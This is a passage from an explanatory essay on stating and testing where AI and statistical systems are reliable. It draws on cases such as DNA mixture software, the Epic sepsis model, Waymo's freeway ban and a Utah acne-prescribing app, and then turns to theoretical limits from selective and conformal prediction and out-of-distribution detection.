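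Software that analyses mixtures of DNA is an example. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, and the software calculates how much more probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed than if he hadn't. This kind of software is mostly programmed rather than learned. People wrote down a statistical model of how DNA behaves in the laboratory's tests, so experts can examine its assumptions in a way that they can't examine the weights of a skin classifier. But they still had to test the software to find out which mixtures it works for.

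In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists that advised the White House, reviewed the evidence. It found that the method's validity had been established for mixtures of up to three people, provided the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and there was enough DNA overall. This is a full specification because a laboratory can estimate the number of contributors and their shares and compare them with the limits.

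In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the DNA sample came from a pistol that police had found in the defendant's house. It contained DNA from three people, and the software attributed about 7% of it to the smallest contributor. The software calculated that the data were about 49 million times more probable if Gissantaner had contributed than if he hadn't. The trial judge excluded the evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held the evidence admissible, which left the defence free to criticise it before a jury.

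A 7% share was outside PCAST's range, but that range reflected what researchers had shown by 2016, not a finding that the software fails below 20%. Later tests could extend it, and in 2018 researchers published results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. So the parties could agree about the sample and still dispute whether it lay within the range where the software was known to work. Rejecting every untested case would discard correct results, but accepting them all would mean relying on the software without knowing whether it works there. Rule 702 doesn't remove this difficulty, but under it the defendant can keep the result out without proving the software unreliable.

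Durán observes that forensic experts who use face recognition have had some protection against its errors, because courts also weigh other evidence, especially DNA. That protection is weaker when there is no DNA, or when the DNA result also depends on software. A party could also offer a machine's output without calling an expert who could be questioned about it. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to such evidence. The federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

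## How do developers and regulators state where a system is reliable, and do the statements hold?

PCAST's limits for DNA software are a specification that a laboratory can apply directly. Chemists, device makers and car companies have written similar descriptions of their own systems, usually because a regulator demanded them. Some of these describe the cases in which the system is reliable, but others describe only its purpose or what its makers designed it to do. Anyone who reads the latter as a record of success may expect too much.

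### Molecules, eyes and drug trials

Regulators often want to know whether a chemical is toxic to fish without testing it on fish. A *quantitative structure-activity relationship*, or QSAR, is a model that predicts such properties from a molecule's structure. In November 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the information that should accompany a QSAR submitted to a regulator. The list in OECD (2004) includes "a defined endpoint", meaning the property the model predicts, and "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the range of chemicals for which one can trust its predictions. Developers should also describe the algorithm unambiguously and report how well the model fits existing data and predicts new cases.

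A simple model of fish poisoning illustrates why the domain is on the list. Many organic chemicals poison fish only by building up in their cell membranes. For these, the more readily a chemical dissolves in oil rather than water, the lower the concentration that kills the fish. Acrolein, a pungent substance found in smoke, is an exception because it reacts with the fish's tissues, and it kills at concentrations thousands of times lower than the rule predicts. A chemist can therefore give the domain as organic chemicals that build up in membranes without reacting with tissue, and can often recognise a reactive chemical from its structural formula, even if nobody has tested it. Chemists can do this because they know why the rule holds, and nobody knows that much about most learned models.

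OECD (2023) kept the domain in its checklist for models and added separate checklists for predictions. One of the things to check about a prediction is whether the substance lies within the model's domain. Regulators who follow this practice check the two parts of the domain requirement separately. (How to draw the boundary is another matter, for which chemists have several statistical methods.)

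Makers of medical devices must state an intended use, meaning the patients and conditions the device is for. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes, and family doctors can use it without an eye specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it onto the market in 2018. According to the FDA's decision summary, the device is for "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy", and doctors may use it with only one camera, the Topcon NW400.

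The current *Indications for Use* from the maker, Digital Diagnostics, sets the minimum age at 22 and excludes patients who are pregnant, who report blurred vision or floaters, or who have been diagnosed with any of several eye diseases. A nurse can check nearly all of this by asking patients or reading their notes. The software itself checks whether the photographs are good enough and gives no result if they aren't, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

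Patients can be excluded for reasons other than the software's accuracy. Retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy, but the software recommends another screening in a year when it finds nothing serious. A pregnant patient could need screening sooner than that even if the result is correct.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the software caught 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy (its recall) and cleared 89.5% of those who didn't (its specificity). How often a positive result is right also depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. If 20% of them have it, then out of 1,000 patients the software flags about 175 who have the disease and 84 who don't, so about two thirds of its positive results are right. If only 5% have it, the software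 flags about 44 who have the disease and 100 who don't, and fewer than a third are right. Both clinics could be following the indications for use exactly, so the stated domain tells a doctor whom to test but not how much to trust a positive result. Since a positive result only leads to a referral, a false alarm means an unnecessary appointment and some worry, and the FDA evidently found this trade-off acceptable.

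FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to assess how credible an AI model is "for a particular context of use" when a company uses it to support an application to sell a drug. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices* lists the seven steps. The first is to define the question, and the second is to define the context of use, which is the part the model will play in answering it.

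One of the FDA's examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants to use a model to identify trial participants at low risk, who could then go home after a dose instead of spending a day in hospital. If the decision is based on the model alone, an error could kill someone, so the company needs stronger evidence than it would if doctors also relied on other tests. The context of use defines what the model must be reliable enough for, but the company still has to find out for which participants it is reliable enough, and present its evidence. As of March 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, not for implementation.

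### Where a driverless car is designed to drive

Makers of driverless cars state an *operational design domain*, or ODD. California's regulations define it as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", including the area, type of road, speeds, weather and time of day. This definition depends on what the system is designed to do, and designers can be too ambitious. Buijsman rejected designers' intentions as a way of choosing the range of cases for this reason.

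In other respects the rule is strict. The revised text that the California Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 requires a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain and certify that it has designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The car therefore has to detect, without a driver's help, when conditions fall outside that domain. This is easy when the limit is a boundary on a map, but it is harder to tell when rain is no longer "light".

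Some self-driving cars have small operating domains. In 2025 the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* listed Zoox as testing in Foster City and a few blocks of San Francisco, in clear conditions, light rain or fog, at up to 45 miles per hour. WeRide could test only by day, in two cities. Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service, has a much wider domain. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways within a mapped area, at all hours and speed limits. It includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road.

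Waymo adds that it may restrict its cars at certain times or around certain road features, and that a car is designed to bring itself to a safe state if it meets conditions outside the current limits. It also validates the system in each new area before driving there without a human driver. These practices are sensible, but a passenger can't learn from them which road features Waymo means. Its description of the domain doesn't mention construction zones.

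### Instructions, cards and warnings

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a more general duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Providers must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report how the system performs for particular groups of people.

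This comes close to requiring a specification. If the makers of the skin classifier knew that it was right for only 68% of atypical patients, they would have to disclose it. But if nobody had counted those patients separately, the circumstance wouldn't be known, and lawyers could argue about whether it was foreseeable. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro's hidden subsets are by definition unrecognised, so a duty to disclose what is known doesn't cover them unless it also leads makers to look for them.

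No provider has to comply with these duties yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, changing the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that other EU laws regulate. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products, so a skin classifier sold as a medical device would have until August 2028.

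Developers already publish some of this information voluntarily. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every model come with a *model card*, a short document on its intended uses, training and test data, and performance for different groups. Their example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. They reported its error rates by age and sex, and found that it often took older men to be smiling when they weren't. They also warned against using the program to judge emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs had judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling.

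Such a card is much harder to write for a model that answers questions about anything. Companies that make general-purpose models publish long *system cards*, but much of the content concerns dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Their statements about accuracy tend to be averages or cautions. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the version that reasons before answering had a factual error rate 65% lower than that of an earlier model, o3. This helps someone choosing between the two models, but not a doctor deciding whether to believe an answer about a rare skin disease, because the remaining errors could be spread evenly or concentrated on rare diseases.

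Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed known limitations, including invented facts and difficulty with complex logical deduction. Logical deduction is at least a specific kind of task, but a user can't easily tell when a deduction is complex enough to worry about. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 advised against using the models on their own in high-stakes situations where a wrong answer would cause harm. Following that advice reduces the harm from errors but doesn't help a user predict where the errors will occur.

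The warnings that people actually see are shorter. In 2025 the notice under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude and Gemini carried similar ones. These notices are true and may make people more careful, but they apply equally to a question about the capital of France and one about the dose of a heart drug. They give users no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so they don't specify where the system is reliable. Companies have some excuse, because chatbots' performance is uneven in ways that are hard to describe.

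### A small domain under supervision

Utah is trying a different approach by letting an AI system do very little and having doctors watch it. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne medicines there without a doctor's visit. The patient photographs her face from five angles and answers questions about her health, then the app scores her acne and chooses a treatment.

The domain is narrow. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight medicines, all creams or gels. It serves adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes severe acne, pills, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Patients who don't meet the criteria go to a human doctor. Nolla's chief executive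 told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so the state has also limited the likely harm from an error.

Doctors check the app's prescriptions in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they review every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400 (or about 500, according to the company's medical adviser), the app sends prescriptions directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, they check at least 10% each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next stage only if its prescriptions match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who shouldn't have the drug at all.

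The second condition is less strict than it sounds. Suppose that five of the first 100 patients ought to be hard stops. An app that misses a quarter of such patients would still have a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of catching all five. Testing the app on 100 patients can show fairly well how it handles ordinary acne, but reveals little about how it handles the rare people it could really hurt. Nolla does have more evidence. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. Agreement with doctors is not quite the same as being right, though it may be the best standard available for a mild skin complaint.

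A more awkward problem is that the app helps decide which patients it may treat. It is for mild to moderate acne, and the app scores the severity. If it mistakes severe acne for moderate acne, or another skin disease for acne, it will treat a patient whom the agreement excludes, and the agreement's wording won't prevent that. In the first stage, a doctor can catch the mistake before the prescription goes out. By the last stage, up to 90% of such mistakes could escape review unless the app flags them or the patient complains. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients provide some protection, and a patient who isn't improving moves to a clinician.

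The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that systems like this can meet the standards required of doctors. Utah has agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company for a year while it collects monthly reports, but it hasn't certified that the system meets those standards. This seems a reasonable way to get evidence about a narrow domain, provided nobody treats it as evidence about a wider one. Nolla's medical adviser would like to offer the service to patients from the age of 13. If the company does so, its results with adults will be only a starting point for judging how reliable the service is with younger patients.

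### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known failure of a stated accuracy figure involves a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors need to treat sepsis early, but it is hard to recognise at that stage. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

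*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Epic, the model's developer, had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The area under the curve measures how often the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, and random guessing would score 0.5.

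A review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Out of 1,000 stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would raise an alert in about 190 stays, and 23 of those would involve sepsis. Doctors would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, and they would get no warning about the other 47 cases.

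In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explains why two sets of researchers got such different results from the same model. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data can do well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. Singh and his colleagues used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, since a warning at that point is of little use.

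*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. If he is right, Epic's claim was too vague rather than false, because its figure was correct for one meaning of "predicts sepsis" while hospitals were buying the model for another. In the OECD's terms, the problem began with the endpoint, before the question of domain arose.

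Epic was also vague about where its sepsis model was reliable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals at the top of that range got the performance Epic had advertised. A hospital could not tell from Epic's figures alone which end of the range it was nearer to.

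In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it was still eligible to predict.

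| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that triggers an alert | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, and three of the four results fall within or above the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic found in its own tests. But the same score means different things in different places, so a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the patients whom a threshold of 14 catches. An alert is also much less informative about the next few hours than about the whole stay. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only one in every 24 to 69 high scores was right.

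The last column results from a stated limit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The limit is clear and any hospital can apply it, which is an improvement on the first version. But it means the figures in the table leave out many of the patients the hospital most needs to find.

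Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that installs the model to test it on its own patients. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version instead of the new one.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo reports that its cars have, on average, 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over comparable driving. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) cites this figure alongside a series of failures in one setting.

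Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled its whole fleet of nearly 3,900 cars to change the software. It resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

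On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. A department spokesman told the Associated Press that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. On the day of the ban it also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other cities, but its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets.

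The 82% figure and the ban are compatible. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same miles, one of them in a freeway construction zone. Waymo's cars could have five in freeway construction zones and 13 everywhere else, for a total of 18, or 82% fewer, and still be five times as dangerous as human drivers in those zones. The figure excludes the actual incursions because they caused no injuries. Most of the miles behind it probably came from ordinary streets, since freeway rides began so recently.

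Waymo's stated operational design domain includes freeways at all hours and makes no exception for construction, so on its ordinary reading it covers a freeway with a lane closed for repairs. It may have accurately described what Waymo designed the cars to do, but it was too broad as a description of where they are reliable.

The cars' recognition failed too, at least some of the time. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the June recall filing, in which Waymo gave two possible causes. The cars were failing to recognise construction zones, or they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". These call for different remedies, because in the first case the car doesn't detect the zone it should stop for or leave, while in the second it detects the zone but drives in anyway to avoid another hazard.

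A narrower ODD would not have solved the first problem. If Waymo had excluded construction zones, a car that failed to recognise one would still have driven into it. The DMV's order avoids this difficulty, intentionally or not, because a car can identify a freeway from its map. But the order also keeps the cars off freeways with no construction, where they may well drive better than people do. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will consider lifting the bar once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

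## Can the boundary of a model's reliability be found from data?

The obvious evidence that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones would be a long run of zones without a mistake. Suppose testers pick 300 zones at random from all those in the state, and a car drives through every one correctly. A car that really failed in 1% of zones would manage this with a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

which is just under one in twenty. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the car fails in less than about 1% of zones. The calculation uses nothing about how the car works, so it applies just as well to a skin classifier that nobody understands.

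The 1% is an average over all the zones the testers sampled from. Grote and colleagues add that a guarantee like this holds only before anyone draws the sample. Unlucky testers may get 300 unusually easy zones, and they could not tell this from the results.

### The price of a detailed map

A doctor who wants to know where the skin classifier is reliable needs more than an average. With twenty yes-or-no conditions about the photograph, giving every combination its own 300 error-free tests would take

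300 × 2²⁰ = 314,572,800

or about 315 million tests. That is more than 7,000 times as many cases as went into the dermatology model that Rikhye and colleagues studied.

Even this would not establish that the classifier is reliable under every combination, because with a million combinations some will pass by luck. If the classifier erred 1% of the time under every combination, about 51,000 of them would still show no errors in 300 tests. To be 95% confident about all the combinations at once, testers would need about 1,680 tests for each, or nearly 1.8 billion in total.

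Nobody tests like this, because people assume that most conditions don't interact. Suppose a failure never requires more than two conditions together, such as a dark photograph and hairy skin. Each test case then counts towards many pairs, and a well-balanced set of about 1,200 cases can give every pairing its 300 tests. If any ten conditions may combine to cause a failure, the minimum rises to about 307,000. The test results won't show which assumption is right, because a set of 1,200 could easily miss a failure that requires eleven particular conditions. If each condition holds half the time, such a failure will come up about once in 2,000 cases.

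This limit follows from arithmetic, so better models won't remove it. It rules out any version of the domain requirement that demands a tested success rate for every combination of conditions. A coarser specification is still workable if somebody has reason to think the finer distinctions don't matter.

### Certainty outside the gap

Another approach, *selective prediction*, lets the model decline some cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures it by *coverage*, the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk*, its error rate on those cases. If the skin classifier declined exactly the atypical patients, its coverage would be 90% and its error rate would fall from 5% to 2%. If it declined a random tenth of patients instead, its error rate would stay at 5%.

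In simple problems, a learner can eliminate the risk of a wrong answer by declining to answer some questions. Suppose a laboratory wants to know what concentration of a disinfectant kills a bacterium. In its trials, the bacteria survived every concentration up to 3% and died at every concentration from 5% upwards. If there is a cut-off below which the bacteria always survive and above which they always die, it must lie between 3% and 5%. The laboratory can then be certain that the bacteria would survive at 2% and die at 8%. It should decline to answer at 4%, because the result depends on where in that range the cut-off lies.

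Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this strategy in 2010 under the name *perfect selective classification*. The learner keeps every rule that fits the data and answers only where all of those rules agree. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) reports their finding that no method that never errs can answer more cases. The learner can leave few cases unanswered. After 99 trials at random concentrations, the next random one has, on average, about a 2% chance of falling in the gap.

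The certainty also holds under a distribution shift. If somebody deliberately picks awkward concentrations, the laboratory will have to decline to answer more often, but it still won't be wrong. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) makes this point about learning a cut-off when an adversary can insert test cases.

All of this assumes that there is a cut-off. Alcohol doesn't have one, because nearly pure alcohol kills bacteria less well than alcohol with some water in it. A laboratory that had tested alcohol only up to 70% would have data that fit a cut-off perfectly, and it would be unjustifiably certain about 99% alcohol. A recording error could also mislead the laboratory. If the real cut-off were 2% and the laboratory had mistakenly recorded that bacteria survived at 3%, it would give wrong answers between 2% and 3% with full confidence.

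So a provable domain depends on an assumption about the true rule. Where there are no data, that assumption has to come from another source, such as what chemists know about disinfectants. This need not undermine the domain requirement, because a chemist with good reason to expect a cut-off has the justified belief it requires, even without proof.

The makers of the skin classifier have no such assumption. Grote and colleagues note that a deep network trained on white noise will fit it closely and then fail on new data. A network that flexible can also fit every photograph in the training set and still classify the next one either way. If the makers kept every set of weights that fits, the resulting models would give the same answers on the training photographs but on hardly any others.

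Engineers therefore give the network a score for how sure it seems and let it decline cases that score below a threshold. The guarantee covers only the average error on the cases it answers, and it holds only while new cases come from the same population as the test cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists four reasons why real systems fall short of the ideal. Some cases are ambiguous for anyone, the model may be too weak, and the makers have to set the threshold from a limited sample. The score may also rank cases badly, so that confident mistakes sit among the correct answers. For a doctor, this may be the most worrying reason, because declining more cases won't reliably remove those mistakes.

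### Three thermometers

Recent work on "robustly reliable" learning extends the idea of agreement to data that may contain errors. Each prediction comes with a guarantee that holds even if a stated number of the training examples are wrong. Earlier versions dealt with yes-or-no answers. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) extends the approach to numerical predictions, where the guarantee is a range.

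Their smallest example is easy to follow if the numbers are temperatures. The temperature changes by at most one degree per kilometre, and at most one of three thermometers is faulty. Two of them, each one kilometre from your house, read 10 and −10 degrees, and the third, ten kilometres from the house, reads 0. The problem is to work out the temperature at the house.

If the thermometer reading 10 is accurate, the temperature at the house is between 9 and 11 degrees. If the one reading −10 is accurate, it is between −11 and −9, and if the distant one is accurate, it is between −10 and 10. The two nearby thermometers are at most two kilometres apart but differ by 20 degrees, so one of them is the faulty thermometer and the distant one is accurate. The temperature at the house is therefore either between 9 and 10 degrees or between −10 and −9. This answer is odd, but the assumptions don't support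 a narrower one.

If none of the data are wrong, the range has a simple formula. Let y be the value at a training example, d its distance from the new case, and L the fastest possible change per unit of distance. Then

lowest possible value = the largest of all the y − L × d

highest possible value = the smallest of all the y + L × d

If a single working thermometer 50 kilometres from the house reads 10 degrees, the reading guarantees only that the house is between −40 and 60 degrees. On this account, reliability has no sharp boundary, because the guarantee weakens with distance until it is useless.

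It also fails if L is wrong. Cold air collecting in a valley can lower the temperature by several degrees within a kilometre, and three readings taken elsewhere won't show this. A meteorologist might know it from experience. With photographs of skin, nobody knows how quickly the right diagnosis can change between similar photographs, or even how best to measure the distance between them. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), which covers yes-or-no answers under attack and under distribution shift, likewise finds large reliable regions when both the boundary and the spread of the data are well behaved.

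### Ninety per cent of which patients?

People who can't justify an assumption about the true rule can still get a weaker guarantee from *conformal prediction*. Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Its makers leave 99 patients' data out of training and proceed as follows.

1. They record how far off the model's prediction was for each of the 99.
2. They sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest, which is, say, 8 units.
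3. For each new patient, they report the model's prediction plus or minus 8.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value. This works for any model, though a poor one produces wide ranges.

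The 90%, though, is an average over patients. The ranges might be right for 97% of the easiest four fifths and for only 62% of the rest:

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90

Barber, Candès and colleagues point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that a method with 95% coverage overall could be wrong about every patient under 25.

A patient wants the 90% guarantee to hold for people exactly like her. Vladimir Vovk proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the population, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If measurements vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% at every input, whatever the population, must report ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. Nobody has treated a patient with exactly her measurements, so unless similar patients respond similarly, her case could be an exception, and only an infinitely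 wide range allows for that.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a more modest guarantee was possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of patients. A crude way to get this is to aim for 98% coverage overall. At most 2% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belonged to one group of that size, they would be only a tenth of it. But the ranges have to be much wider, and they proved that essentially no method does better. The same guarantee for every group that makes up at least 1% of patients would require aiming for 99.9% overall.

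This theorem covers every group that anyone could define, including ones no doctor would think of. The problem mostly goes away for groups named in advance. A hospital that suspects the difficult fifth can run the procedure separately for those patients, and they will get 90% coverage too, with wider ranges. The method needs at least nine patients in a group to give a finite 90% range.

A guarantee for "patients similar to this one" is harder to give. Barber and colleagues showed that it can be useful when there are many cases with few measurements each. But once there are more than about twice as many measurements per case as there are cases, it is as demanding as a guarantee for every possible group. The proof of this limit assumes continuous measurements and a slightly stronger form of guarantee. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so even 75,000 photographs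 would be too few for a method that compares raw pixels. Researchers have since looked for compromises, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes one that assumes a particular form for the spread of the model's errors.

These results are theorems too, and they rule out a domain requirement for an assumption-free guarantee for each individual patient. They don't rule out a requirement for a guarantee about a group, such as adults with a lesion on the trunk. The more serious difficulty is that somebody must name the groups first, and nobody has named Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro's hidden subsets.

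### How far is too far?

Perhaps a computer could find the boundary by checking whether a new case resembles the training data, without anyone naming groups. Chemists have long done this for models covered by the OECD's rule about domains, and map-makers have adopted the idea.

Ecologists train models on field samples and then map, for example, how many worms live in the soil across the Earth, including places nobody has sampled. Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed marking an "area of applicability" on such maps in *Predicting into unknown space?*. For each place, they measure how far its climate and other properties are from those of the most similar training site, giving more weight to the properties that matter most to the model. They then divide this distance by the average distance between training sites. In their illustration, the distance to the most similar site is 2.46 and the average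 is 2.29, so the place scores 1.07.

Meyer and Pebesma take the threshold from *cross-validation*, in which a model's makers repeatedly hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and test on the part they held back. Each training site gets a score based on its distance from the nearest site outside its part. A new place lies outside the area if it scores higher than 95% of the training sites. They tried this on 972 simulated mapping tasks, where they knew the true values everywhere. Inside the area, the model's error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. Outside the area, the model's error was considerably larger.

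This is a real specification, because anyone with the software can apply it to a new place. But it only marks where the model's known error rate holds, and that rate may be very high. A competence domain also requires the error to be low enough for the intended use.

A model's measured error rate depends on how its makers split the data. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a world map of soil worms that seemed to explain 46% of the variation when its makers held back random sites, but only 19% when they held back whole regions. In simulations, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that every kind of cross-validation they tried was too optimistic when the model had to predict for a new region. Restricting the predictions to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the truth. They also warn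 that if the model leaves out an important property, a new region can resemble the training data in every property the model includes and still behave differently.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, measure how familiar an input is by the density of training examples around it. They use density instead of distance to the nearest example so that one stray example doesn't make a whole neighbourhood count as familiar. They acknowledge that a model's domain has no "unique, universal definition", and they try several. Under one lenient definition, a prediction is in the domain if it is more accurate than guessing the average.

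Their method worked very well for groups of predictions and less well for single ones. When they grouped the predictions of one model, which estimates the strength of steel, by how unusual the inputs were, a cut-off separated the good groups from the bad ones without a mistake. For single predictions, the best cut-off they found accepted all of them, and only 49% beat the average. Errors are partly due to chance, so a prediction far from the data can still be close to the truth. How unusual an input is gives good evidence of how well a model does on that kind of case, but it may be weak evidence about a single prediction.

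That is enough for some purposes. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) searched for surfaces that release electrons unusually easily or with unusual difficulty. They used Schultz and colleagues' method to screen about 11 million surfaces and kept 10.5 million. Their cut-off was stricter than the one Schultz and colleagues had used, because they wanted only highly reliable predictions. They then ran slower, more exact calculations on about 1,500 finalists and found that 436 had the extreme values they were looking for. If the screen wrongly lets a surface through, the slower calculations can catch the mistake and only some computer time is wasted, whereas a doctor who cancels a biopsy because of a model's prediction has no such check.

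In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a small network to find breast cancer in images of lymph nodes from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 images from another. Its score for ranking cancerous tissue above healthy tissue fell from 0.98 to 0.94. They used the network's internal representation to measure how far each new image lay from the training images. The median distance was 0.19 for images it got wrong and 0.11 for those it got right, so greater distance was associated with errors. But a hospital that rejected every image beyond a distance of about 0.21 would discard a tenth of the correct answers and still accept more than half of the wrong ones.

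### Why no detector works for everything

Better detectors may improve on these figures, but there is a limit to what any detector can do. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that trains only on familiar cases and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The paper calls this task learnable if some method, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance whatever the mixture. It proves that the task isn't learnable in general. As one would expect, learnability can fail when the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar, but it can also fail when the two kinds never overlap.

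*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the result by showing that no method works for every situation, even when the two kinds never overlap and the amount of data needed is allowed to differ between situations.

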